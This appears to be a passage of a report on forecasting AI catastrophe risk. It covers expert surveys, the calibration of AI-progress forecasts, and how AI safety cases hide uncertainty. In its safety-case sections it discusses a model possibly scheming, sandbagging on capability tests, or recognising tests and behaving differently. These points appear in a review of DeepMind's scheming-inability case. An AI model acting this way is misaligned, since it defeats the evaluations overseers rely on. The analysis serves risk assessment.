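| Paul | 20 / 25 / 20 / 20 / 15 | 0.15 | 1.83 | 46% |
| Clara | 50 / 25 / 10 / 10 / 5 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 50% |

Paul's variance is more than three times Nadia's, but as a share of the maximum possible variance, his is only one and a half times hers. Much of the gap therefore arises because variance is limited near the ends of the scale. Clara is also an optimist, and she is less sure than Paul by this corrected measure.

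A simpler test, which would need no correction, is to compare the variances of optimists and pessimists whose means are equally far from the middle of the scale. A pessimist who gave Nadia's answers in reverse order would have a mean of −1.475 and the same variance as Nadia. If optimists had smaller variances in this comparison, the ends of the scale couldn't explain the difference. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison in their main text, and nobody else appears to have published it.

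The test's result would depend on how the outcomes are scored, and few people think extinction is only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance. If extremely bad outcomes scored −20, Nadia would be at 21% of her maximum and Paul at 69%. The test would also miss part of each person's uncertainty. Nadia gives extinction-level outcomes a 0.5% chance, but her answer doesn't show whether she would be surprised to learn that the right figure was 5%. Because the outcomes are still unknown, the test could find a link between expected harm and spread without showing that anybody was biased.

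### What a median of 2% leaves out

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent estimates. About once a month, its organisers survey AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026, they asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

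The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median of 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

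A median doesn't show how high the upper estimates go. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points. By Howard's argument, a policymaker who thought each respondent equally likely to be right should start from the mean, which is more than three times the median.

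Experts can also agree on 2% while being very unsure. A panellist might accept the medians of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, and see a one in four chance of rapid progress, with slow progress otherwise. Her overall estimate is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Her uncertainty about which path AI will take gives that estimate a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, even if she has no doubts about either median. Another panellist might be certain that the risk is 2% whichever path AI takes, and the survey would record the same answer for both.

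If the first panellist ruled out rapid progress, her estimate would fall to 1% and all of this spread would disappear. She would have left out a possibility, like a forecaster who overlooks a way for things to fail. Whether she was biased would depend on whether she had good reason to be so sure of slow progress.

LEAP doesn't show how common such certainty is. Its first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the organisers had asked what share of panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes a reader's objection to the report's wording and a note that the organisers then corrected it.

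### How much of the variation lies within each expert

On questions about quantities, such as how much electricity AI will use, LEAP panellists do give ranges, in the form of a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and combined the curves into one distribution. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between their central estimates.

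The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and half of the experts' central estimates lay between 9% and 30%. Each expert also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, and the medians of these were 9% and 28%. The experts' own ranges were therefore about as wide as the spread of their central estimates, so measuring uncertainty by disagreement alone would miss about half of the variance.

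The split is less precise than it looks, because the extremes of each panellist's probability distribution were estimated by fitting a curve to three numbers from the middle. It also doesn't show whether the ranges were wide enough. It doesn't apply directly to the catastrophe estimates, because each panellist gave a single probability rather than a range.

Forecasts about driverless taxis allow a rough check on whether people who expected less progress were also more certain of their forecasts. Panellists predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. The ranges below run from the median of each group's 25th-percentile forecasts to the median of its 75th-percentile forecasts.

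| Group | Median forecast | Range | Width in percentage points | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 8–35% | 27 | 1.8 |
| Public | 12% | 5–20% | 15 | 1.6 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 4–20% | 16 | 1.8 |

The superforecasters and the public gave lower forecasts than the experts, and their ranges were much narrower in percentage points. In log-odds, the superforecasters' range was as wide as the experts', although the superforecasters expected less than half as many trips, and the public's range was slightly narrower. Most of the apparent link between lower forecasts and narrower ranges therefore comes from the choice of scale.

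These ranges describe groups, so the forecaster who gave the median 25th percentile may not be the one who gave the median 75th. Analyzing each forecaster's own range would come much closer to answering the question, but Murphy and colleagues left that for later work.

Individuals' own uncertainty made up only 37% of the variation in public forecasts, a smaller share than among the experts. A smaller share can mean that people gave narrower ranges or that they disagreed more with each other. The public disagreed a lot about driverless taxis, where the median estimate was 12% and half of the central estimates lay between 5% and 29%.

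### Distributions over severity

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in a format close to the five-outcome question, but with more detail about harm. It was a Delphi exercise, in which people usually answer, see how others answered and then reconsider. For each of 24 risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of privacy, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

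The median expert in LEAP put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Most of the difference from the MIT study is probably due to how each defines a catastrophe. In the MIT study, it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold was the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050.

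The MIT figures are hard to accept together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts may have expected the catastrophes to overlap heavily. The survey's format may also have raised the numbers, because people who know little about a set of possibilities tend to give each a similar probability, and an equal share of five levels is 20%.

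Grace and colleagues' results fit this second explanation. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% when it was one of five options, but between 14% and 19% when they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. An equal share is 20% with five options and 50% with the two possible answers to a direct question. The questions also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

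If answers do drift towards equal shares, low estimates will come with narrow ranges because well-informed people's answers drift less, as with Ana and Ben, rather than because optimists are biased. The MIT data could help test this, since the experts presumably knew some of the 24 risks much better than others.

### Agreement among AI forecasters

AI models now also forecast these risks. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that combines the estimates of four leading models. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure. Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. Two months earlier, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, so these estimates deserve about as much weight as those of skilled human forecasters.

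The models' estimates span a fivefold range, much narrower than the range among human experts. The models were trained on much of the same text and may share the same errors, so their four similar answers are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. The narrower range therefore doesn't show greater certainty or knowledge.

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested whether agreement between AI forecasters indicates accuracy. Seven versions of Google's Gemini models with different instructions forecast the returns on 232 shares and other assets over about three months, on four occasions. Their average forecast was off by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they agreed most, and by 21.1 points in the quarter where they differed most. Agreement therefore seemed to be a good sign of accuracy.

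A forecast of no change did almost exactly as well as the models, with errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points. The models had agreed about assets whose prices barely move, which are easier for anyone to forecast, so their agreement wasn't evidence of special insight. AI catastrophe has no record of calm and volatile periods to compare against, which makes agreement about it even harder to interpret.

### Forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

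No one can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against the outcome. Forecasts of AI capabilities are the nearest substitute, because many of their outcomes are known and LEAP's experts thought that faster progress meant more danger.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute picked in 2000, with $1 million for the first correct solution to each (Fortune, 2026). In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

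Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this alone doesn't show that the median expert was wrong. The speed is stronger evidence, because someone who spread the 20% evenly over the years to 2030 would have given only about 4% to a solution within the first year or so. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were further off. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve long-standing problems of this kind within 27 years, and it took three years.

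LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in programming. They expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows the same pattern over a longer period. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted near-term events and long-run threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

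| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can give a low probability to what later happens because their central estimate is low or because their range is narrow. Suppose a benchmark score ends up above 80. A forecaster whose belief was a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 would have given that a 9% chance, as would one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The table doesn't show which of the two explains the low probabilities, although superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than specialists.

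Across all 38 resolved questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from green technology, and the specialists were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists seem to have expected more from technology of every kind, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

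### Whether the ranges were wide enough

A few forecasting exercises have collected ranges, which are more informative than single probabilities. In a survey run by the AI Digest website, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025, and about a third of them added 80% intervals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the outcome for each of five benchmarks, compared with 73% for the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem and 58% for AI companies' revenue. Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome.

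That is close to 80%, and far better than the 36% that Ben-David and colleagues found among finance executives. But the evidence is weaker than the number of intervals suggests, because more than 100 people forecast each of just seven outcomes. People who volunteer an interval may also be more careful than those who don't. And these forecasters were far from typical, since three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether people who expect little harm give wide enough ranges.

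An older analysis, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found much worse calibration. Of 16 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, only two had outcomes between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast, while about eight would be expected from well-calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, such forecasts would have about a 0.2% chance of two or fewer outcomes in that range.

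In *You should forecast the future of AI*, computer scientist Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions. Half ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. Participants could sign up for yearly emails from Carlini, from 2026 to 2030, on how their predictions had held up. Because each participant answers both kinds of question, a researcher could check whether the people who expected slow progress also missed more often.

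### Slow progress, low risk and confidence

Forecasters who expect slow AI progress have an obvious reason to give low estimates of risk, but there is little evidence that they are also unusually sure of themselves. If they were, their belief about the pace of AI would produce both a low estimate and a narrow range.

In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The second group predicted slower improvement on the benchmarks and scored slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). Forecasters who underestimated progress and were too sure of their forecasts should have scored worse. Near-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with estimates of long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

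People who expect less AI progress do not always expect less harm, since they may think AI will cause accidents because it stays mediocre. LEAP's superforecasters predicted slightly slower progress than its experts overall, but their median chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was higher than the experts', at 70%. The public also expected less progress than the experts on most questions, but put the chance of such an event at only 35%.

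Arithmetic is a better way to judge the confidence behind very low estimates of catastrophe. A 2023 project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The figures are now old, but they show what a low mean implies. If a sceptic's 0.12% was a mean, the sceptic could give at most a 0.6% chance that 20% was the right figure, because 0.6% × 20% is 0.12%. A sceptic who thought the other side was even 5% likely to be right would have had an estimate of at least 1%.

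A mean estimate of 20% doesn't show how certain a concerned participant is, since they could be almost certain of that number or have hardly any idea. But a very low estimate implies that the forecaster is sure the risk isn't high, unless the number was only a typical value rather than a mean. That confidence may be justified, but superforecasters had given an average probability of less than 10% to what AI then achieved, which is a reason to doubt anyone whose 99.4% certainty depends on AI advancing slowly.

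How people respond to surprises could reveal more. Two forecasters might both accept LEAP's figures of a 1% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Both might also think AI had a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 if progress was rapid and a 4% chance if it was slow. The first forecaster had given rapid progress a 10% chance. After AI solves a problem, Bayes' theorem raises this to 53%, and the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe rises from 1.4% to 3.1%. The second had given rapid progress only a 1% chance, which rises to 9%, and the estimate of catastrophe rises from about 1.0% to 1.4%.

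LEAP's 2% estimate predates the Navier–Stokes result. If its organisers ask the same people again, they can see who revised their estimates and by how much. A forecaster who barely changed their estimate may have had good separate reasons for expecting little harm, or may have originally given rapid progress too low a probability.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable for governments to base policy on, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the answer. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and success with ordinary forecasts is a poor guide to whose judgement about extinction to trust. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper, so he presumably doesn't object to forecasting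 AI in general.

Ordinary scores hardly penalise mistakes about rare events. The Brier score, a common method, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose many dangers each have a true chance of 1%. Someone who says 1% every time will score 0.0099 on average, and someone who says 0.1% will score 0.00998. The second forecaster understates every danger tenfold but scores less than 1% worse.

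Survey answers also change with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment by any route, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%, even though this is only one of the possible routes. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the chance that every occupation would be fully automatable didn't reach 50% until 2116.

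Grace and colleagues concede that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, but reply that everyone has to rely on educated guesses and that AI researchers are among the best placed to make them. A government that ignores the estimates must still decide whether to require safeguards, and its decision will be sensible only if the risk is within some range, even if it never puts a number on that risk.

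The objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can justify the confidence that a figure of 0.12% requires. Unreliability is a reason to widen the range, which usually raises the mean when the median is small.

Comparisons between risk estimates may be right even when the estimates themselves are wrong. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If they had understated both risks by the same factor, that ratio would still be right, and it would help a government decide how closely to watch the pace of AI.

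Surveys are of little use for checking a strict limit on risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. That difference is almost as large as the gap between a 10% chance and one in ten million a year, the limit in a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues.

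## How safety cases treat doubt

A developer that must show its AI system meets a strict limit on risk may write a safety case. The conclusion is usually a yes or a no, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Decision-makers want a yes or no because they must either deploy the system or hold it back. But the author may have relied on dozens of uncertain judgements, and the conclusion shows none of that uncertainty. The author also usually works for the developer and sets out to support the conclusion, so the safety case could easily be both optimistic and overprecise.

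In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to account for the missing uncertainty by asking how confident a reader should be in a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They used a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

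An author who follows Assurance 2.0 first argues for safety by breaking the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. The author and outside critics then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from evidence to claim. If a developer cites a successful shutdown drill, for example, a critic might reply that managers under commercial pressure would ignore the protocol. Finally, the author lists the remaining doubts, and someone has to decide whether the risk they carry is acceptable.

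Much of the spread disappears while the author builds the argument. Evidence is rarely conclusive, so the author weighs it and, if it is strong enough, treats the claim as true from then on. If the threshold is 95% confidence, a claim held with 96% confidence counts the same as one held with 99.99%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say what the threshold should be, presumably because it depends on how dangerous the system is.

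An author who already believes the system is safe will also reach any such threshold more easily. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. An author who was 95% sure beforehand becomes 97.4% sure, while a reviewer who started at 50% reaches only 67%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking at how much the evidence raised the author's confidence, which here is only 2.4 percentage points.

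### The cyber argument in numbers

Assurance 2.0 also allows an author to put probabilities on the lowest-level claims and combine them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on one small part of the cyber argument, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline. That claim depends on three smaller ones, each of which needs both evidence and a supporting assumption, for example that the shutdown drill resembled real conditions. They invented the probabilities for illustration.

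| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the supporting assumption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Staff take the AI offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The argument also depends on the claim, held with 80% confidence, that no time passes between these steps. If all seven judgements are independent, the chance that every one is right is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or 17%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts (the chance that each judgement is wrong) from 100%, which gives a lower limit on that chance even if the judgements are not independent. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the lower limit is zero.

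Under either rule, each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3% confidence for this one fragment to reach 95%. A full safety case has many more parts. With 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, overall confidence would be about 50%.

Authors can also get a higher result under these rules by leaving things out. An author who never asked whether staff would really take the AI offline would get 31% instead of 17%. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors raise the result by hand to credit a more detailed argument, but this correction is subjective, and an optimistic author could misuse it. They also warn that the numbers mean little in absolute terms and are better for comparing options. In the example, resolving the main doubt about monitoring would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%, which is some reason to start with monitoring.

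For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who write and review safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence in a case, and only one had a positive view. The paper describes an alternative, which is to count how many of the known doubts the case's writer has resolved, such as seven out of eight. The count doesn't show how serious the eighth doubt is, and a writer could improve it by listing trivial doubts that are easy to answer.

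### Fifty copies of one forecaster

Some of the lowest-level claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The exercise stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

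The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters on 100 of the site's questions whose answers were already known. Barrett and colleagues then asked it how likely eight doubts about the cyber argument were to prove correct. Its estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that developers might not be willing to shut a system down. Its estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the training that testers use to bring out its abilities, was 19%.

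Each figure came with a margin of 4 to 7 points, which is the standard deviation across ten repeats of the whole exercise. The margin shows only that the panel gives similar answers each time, though a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the estimate. A panel that always answered 70% would have a margin of zero, even if the true figure were very different. The final estimates also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, which would favor stubborn forecasters as well as well-informed ones.

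Pushing the copies towards consensus may even have hidden some disagreement that was useful for judging uncertainty. On the Metaculus questions, the copies tended to disagree more when the panel was wrong, although the evidence for this was marginal (p = 0.053).

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers were hard to justify, partly because so many rest on judgements about a new technology. They also ran into a circular problem. The developer relies on monitoring to catch kinds of attack nobody has seen before, so some doubt about whether it works will always remain. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from that doubt, which means estimating the harm from attacks nobody can yet describe.

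### Evidence that overlaps

Several pieces of evidence can make an author much too confident if they share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous attack. A model without the ability always fails a test of it, and a model with the ability fails 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. If the model fails one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

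(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 7.0%.

If the model fails five tests and the developer treats them as independent, the 0.3 becomes 0.3⁵ and the estimated chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.06%. But if the testers wrote all the prompts in the same way, a dangerous model that fails one test will probably fail the next. If it has a 90% chance of failing each test after the first, the estimate should be 4.7%, nearly 80 times as high. Treating the tests as independent makes the developer's estimate too low and the developer too certain of it.

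Barrett and colleagues give the general rule. If C is the claim, and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then adding E₂ multiplies confidence in C by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁).

The ratio is close to 1 when E₁ already leads us to expect E₂. In the example, a second independent test would raise confidence that the model is harmless from 93.0% to 97.8%, but the overlapping test raises it only to 93.7%.

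A similar problem affects a safety case Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the tests of the model's stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Partly for this reason, the reviewers used verbal ratings instead of probabilities. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on tasks like these, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth needed to cause severe harm in real use.

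Ignoring overlap can also make an author too doubtful. The three tasks in the cyber argument may depend on the same budget. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the budget is adequate, and that each task has a 95% chance of succeeding if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. Each task then has an 84% chance of succeeding overall. Multiplying gives a 59% chance that all three succeed, but the correct figure is 70%, because they tend to succeed together. They also tend to fail together, so if any one of them were enough to prevent harm, multiplying would put the chance of harm at 0.4% when the correct figure is 4.3%. Assuming independence is therefore particularly dangerous for developers who rely on several layers of protection.

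### What 99% confidence leaves open

A safety case can state both a limit on risk and a level of confidence in that limit. For example, an author might be 99% confident that a system has at most a 0.1% chance of failing when someone uses it. This claim gives only one point on the author's probability distribution for the chance of failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how high the mean of that distribution could be.

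Let y be the claimed limit and x the author's doubt, so that the author is 1 − x confident that the chance of failure is at most y. Values up to y have a total probability of 1 − x, so they add at most (1 − x)y to the mean. Values above y have a total probability of x. None of them can exceed 1, so they add at most x. The mean therefore cannot be higher than

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With y = 0.001 and x = 0.01, the limit is 0.01099, or about 1.1%. The mean could be as low as 0.001% if the author thinks the system is probably perfect and otherwise only just worse than claimed. The standard deviation could be anything from almost zero to about 10 percentage points. A reader who knows only the claim and the confidence can't tell which of these beliefs the author holds.

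Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from doubt. Making the claim a thousand times stronger, at 0.0001%, would only lower the worst-case mean to 1.0%, whereas halving the doubt would lower it to 0.6%. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million a year. To guarantee a mean below that limit in this way, an author would need the doubt to be less than one in ten million, even when claiming that the system poses no risk. Bloomfield and colleagues think that experts are unlikely to express even 99.999% confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

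British nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s. The software for shutting down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. After reviewing the rest of the plant's protection, they found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, write that the reasoning at one stage was to treat the weaker figure as certain because there was fair confidence in the stronger one. By the formula, that is justified only if confidence in one in 10,000 is at least 99.91%. Later testing did support the figure of one in 1,000.

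The worst case assumes that the system fails every time if the claim is wrong, but a few successful uses would rule that out. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. They calculate that the highest possible mean failure rate is 1.05% before any testing, 0.30% after one success and 0.057% after 50. This mean never falls below 0.05% unless the expert adds another judgement, such as some chance that the system has no faults.

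This relies on tests that resemble real use and on testers who notice every failure. The reviewers of the DeepMind case pointed out that DeepMind had not proved the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities). If a model can recognise tests and behave differently in them, even thousands of tests without a failure may be weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

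### How sure twelve experts were

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a European nuclear research project. The experts heard a presentation, could request more information, saw what the others had requested and then discussed their judgements. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail in less than 1% of demands.

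Even among these more confident experts, the mean failure rate was about 1%, right at the limit. Their beliefs were skewed toward higher rates, so the mean was well above the rate they thought most likely. A report that they were 90% confident in the system would be true, but it would hide this and leave out the three doubters.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, requires at least 70% confidence in some kinds of hardware data. In a model by Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert who considers a failure rate of 0.3% most likely, and is 67% confident that the rate is below 1%, has a mean estimate of 1%. An expert could therefore come close to the standard's required confidence that the rate is below a limit, even though their mean estimate is at that limit. The experiment doesn't show that the experts were overprecise, because it did not compare their judgements with a known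 failure rate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a similar point in 2010 about arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An argument that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion gives only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If there is a realistic chance that the argument contains a mistake, that chance can add far more to the total risk than the one in a billion.

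Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, applied the same reasoning to aircraft and other critical systems. Suppose engineers claim a one in a billion chance of an accident per flight, and there is a 99% chance that they are right. If they are wrong, the chance is at most one in 1,000. The overall risk could then be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

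or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. If the wrong claim could mean certain failure, the calculation becomes the x + y − xy bound.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) is often well below the worst case. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument that a new AI model is harmless should return to roughly the risk estimate they would have made without it. If that estimate was a 0.1% chance of disaster in a year, and the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the overall risk is about one in 20,000. That is still 500 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

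It is hard to say how often careful safety claims turn out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as bad examples, and recommend that companies and regulators study how often such claims have failed, and by how much. Strigini said in a talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), that expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and stressed that the problem was not human wickedness.

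### Authors who set out to show safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for reasons why it is. Leveson recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

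The best-known example of the problem is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the danger. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

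The same people appear to have been both optimistic and too certain. But the inquiry took place because of the accident, and safety cases that turn out to be right do not lead to inquiries. The people involved also neglected a hazard, which lowers both the estimate and its spread even without a separate tendency towards overprecision.

Defenders of safety cases reply that people would be biased without them too, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to criticise. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* requires the people writing a safety case to include defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with them. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming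 that the system was safe.

The review of the DeepMind case supports this reply. DeepMind stated its premise that an AI would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, so the reviewers could look for counterexamples. They cited two failures that required no stealth, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. However, DeepMind also listed several doubts of its own without saying how large they were or why they were acceptable, so readers could not tell how wide its range was.

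Barrett and colleagues compare developers and critics to opposing lawyers, whose biases should roughly cancel out. This may work better for the central estimate than for the uncertainty around it. If a developer is sure that a risk is 0.01% and a critic is sure that it is 5%, a judge may settle on a figure in between, but neither side has given an honest range.

Very little direct evidence shows that people who expect an AI system to be safe also understate their uncertainty. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Nobody appears to have asked people who write safety cases for ranges and compared those ranges with what happened. The numerical studies come mainly from nuclear power and other older industries. The evidence about AI consists mostly of a worked example with invented probabilities and a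 review of one published case. The AI evidence shows that writers can leave out uncertainty, but not that the most optimistic writers leave out the most.

### Risk models that keep the uncertainty

Researchers are also working on models to estimate the risk itself, not just confidence in an argument about it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two approaches. One estimates the risk from particular scenarios, and the other uses Bayesian networks to set thresholds. After a workshop with 22 experts, they listed open questions, including how to combine evidence and how to validate the models.

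A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It could include the budget that the three cyber tasks share, which would avoid the mistake of treating the tasks as independent. The one practitioner in the interviews who liked quantitative methods had used these networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities.

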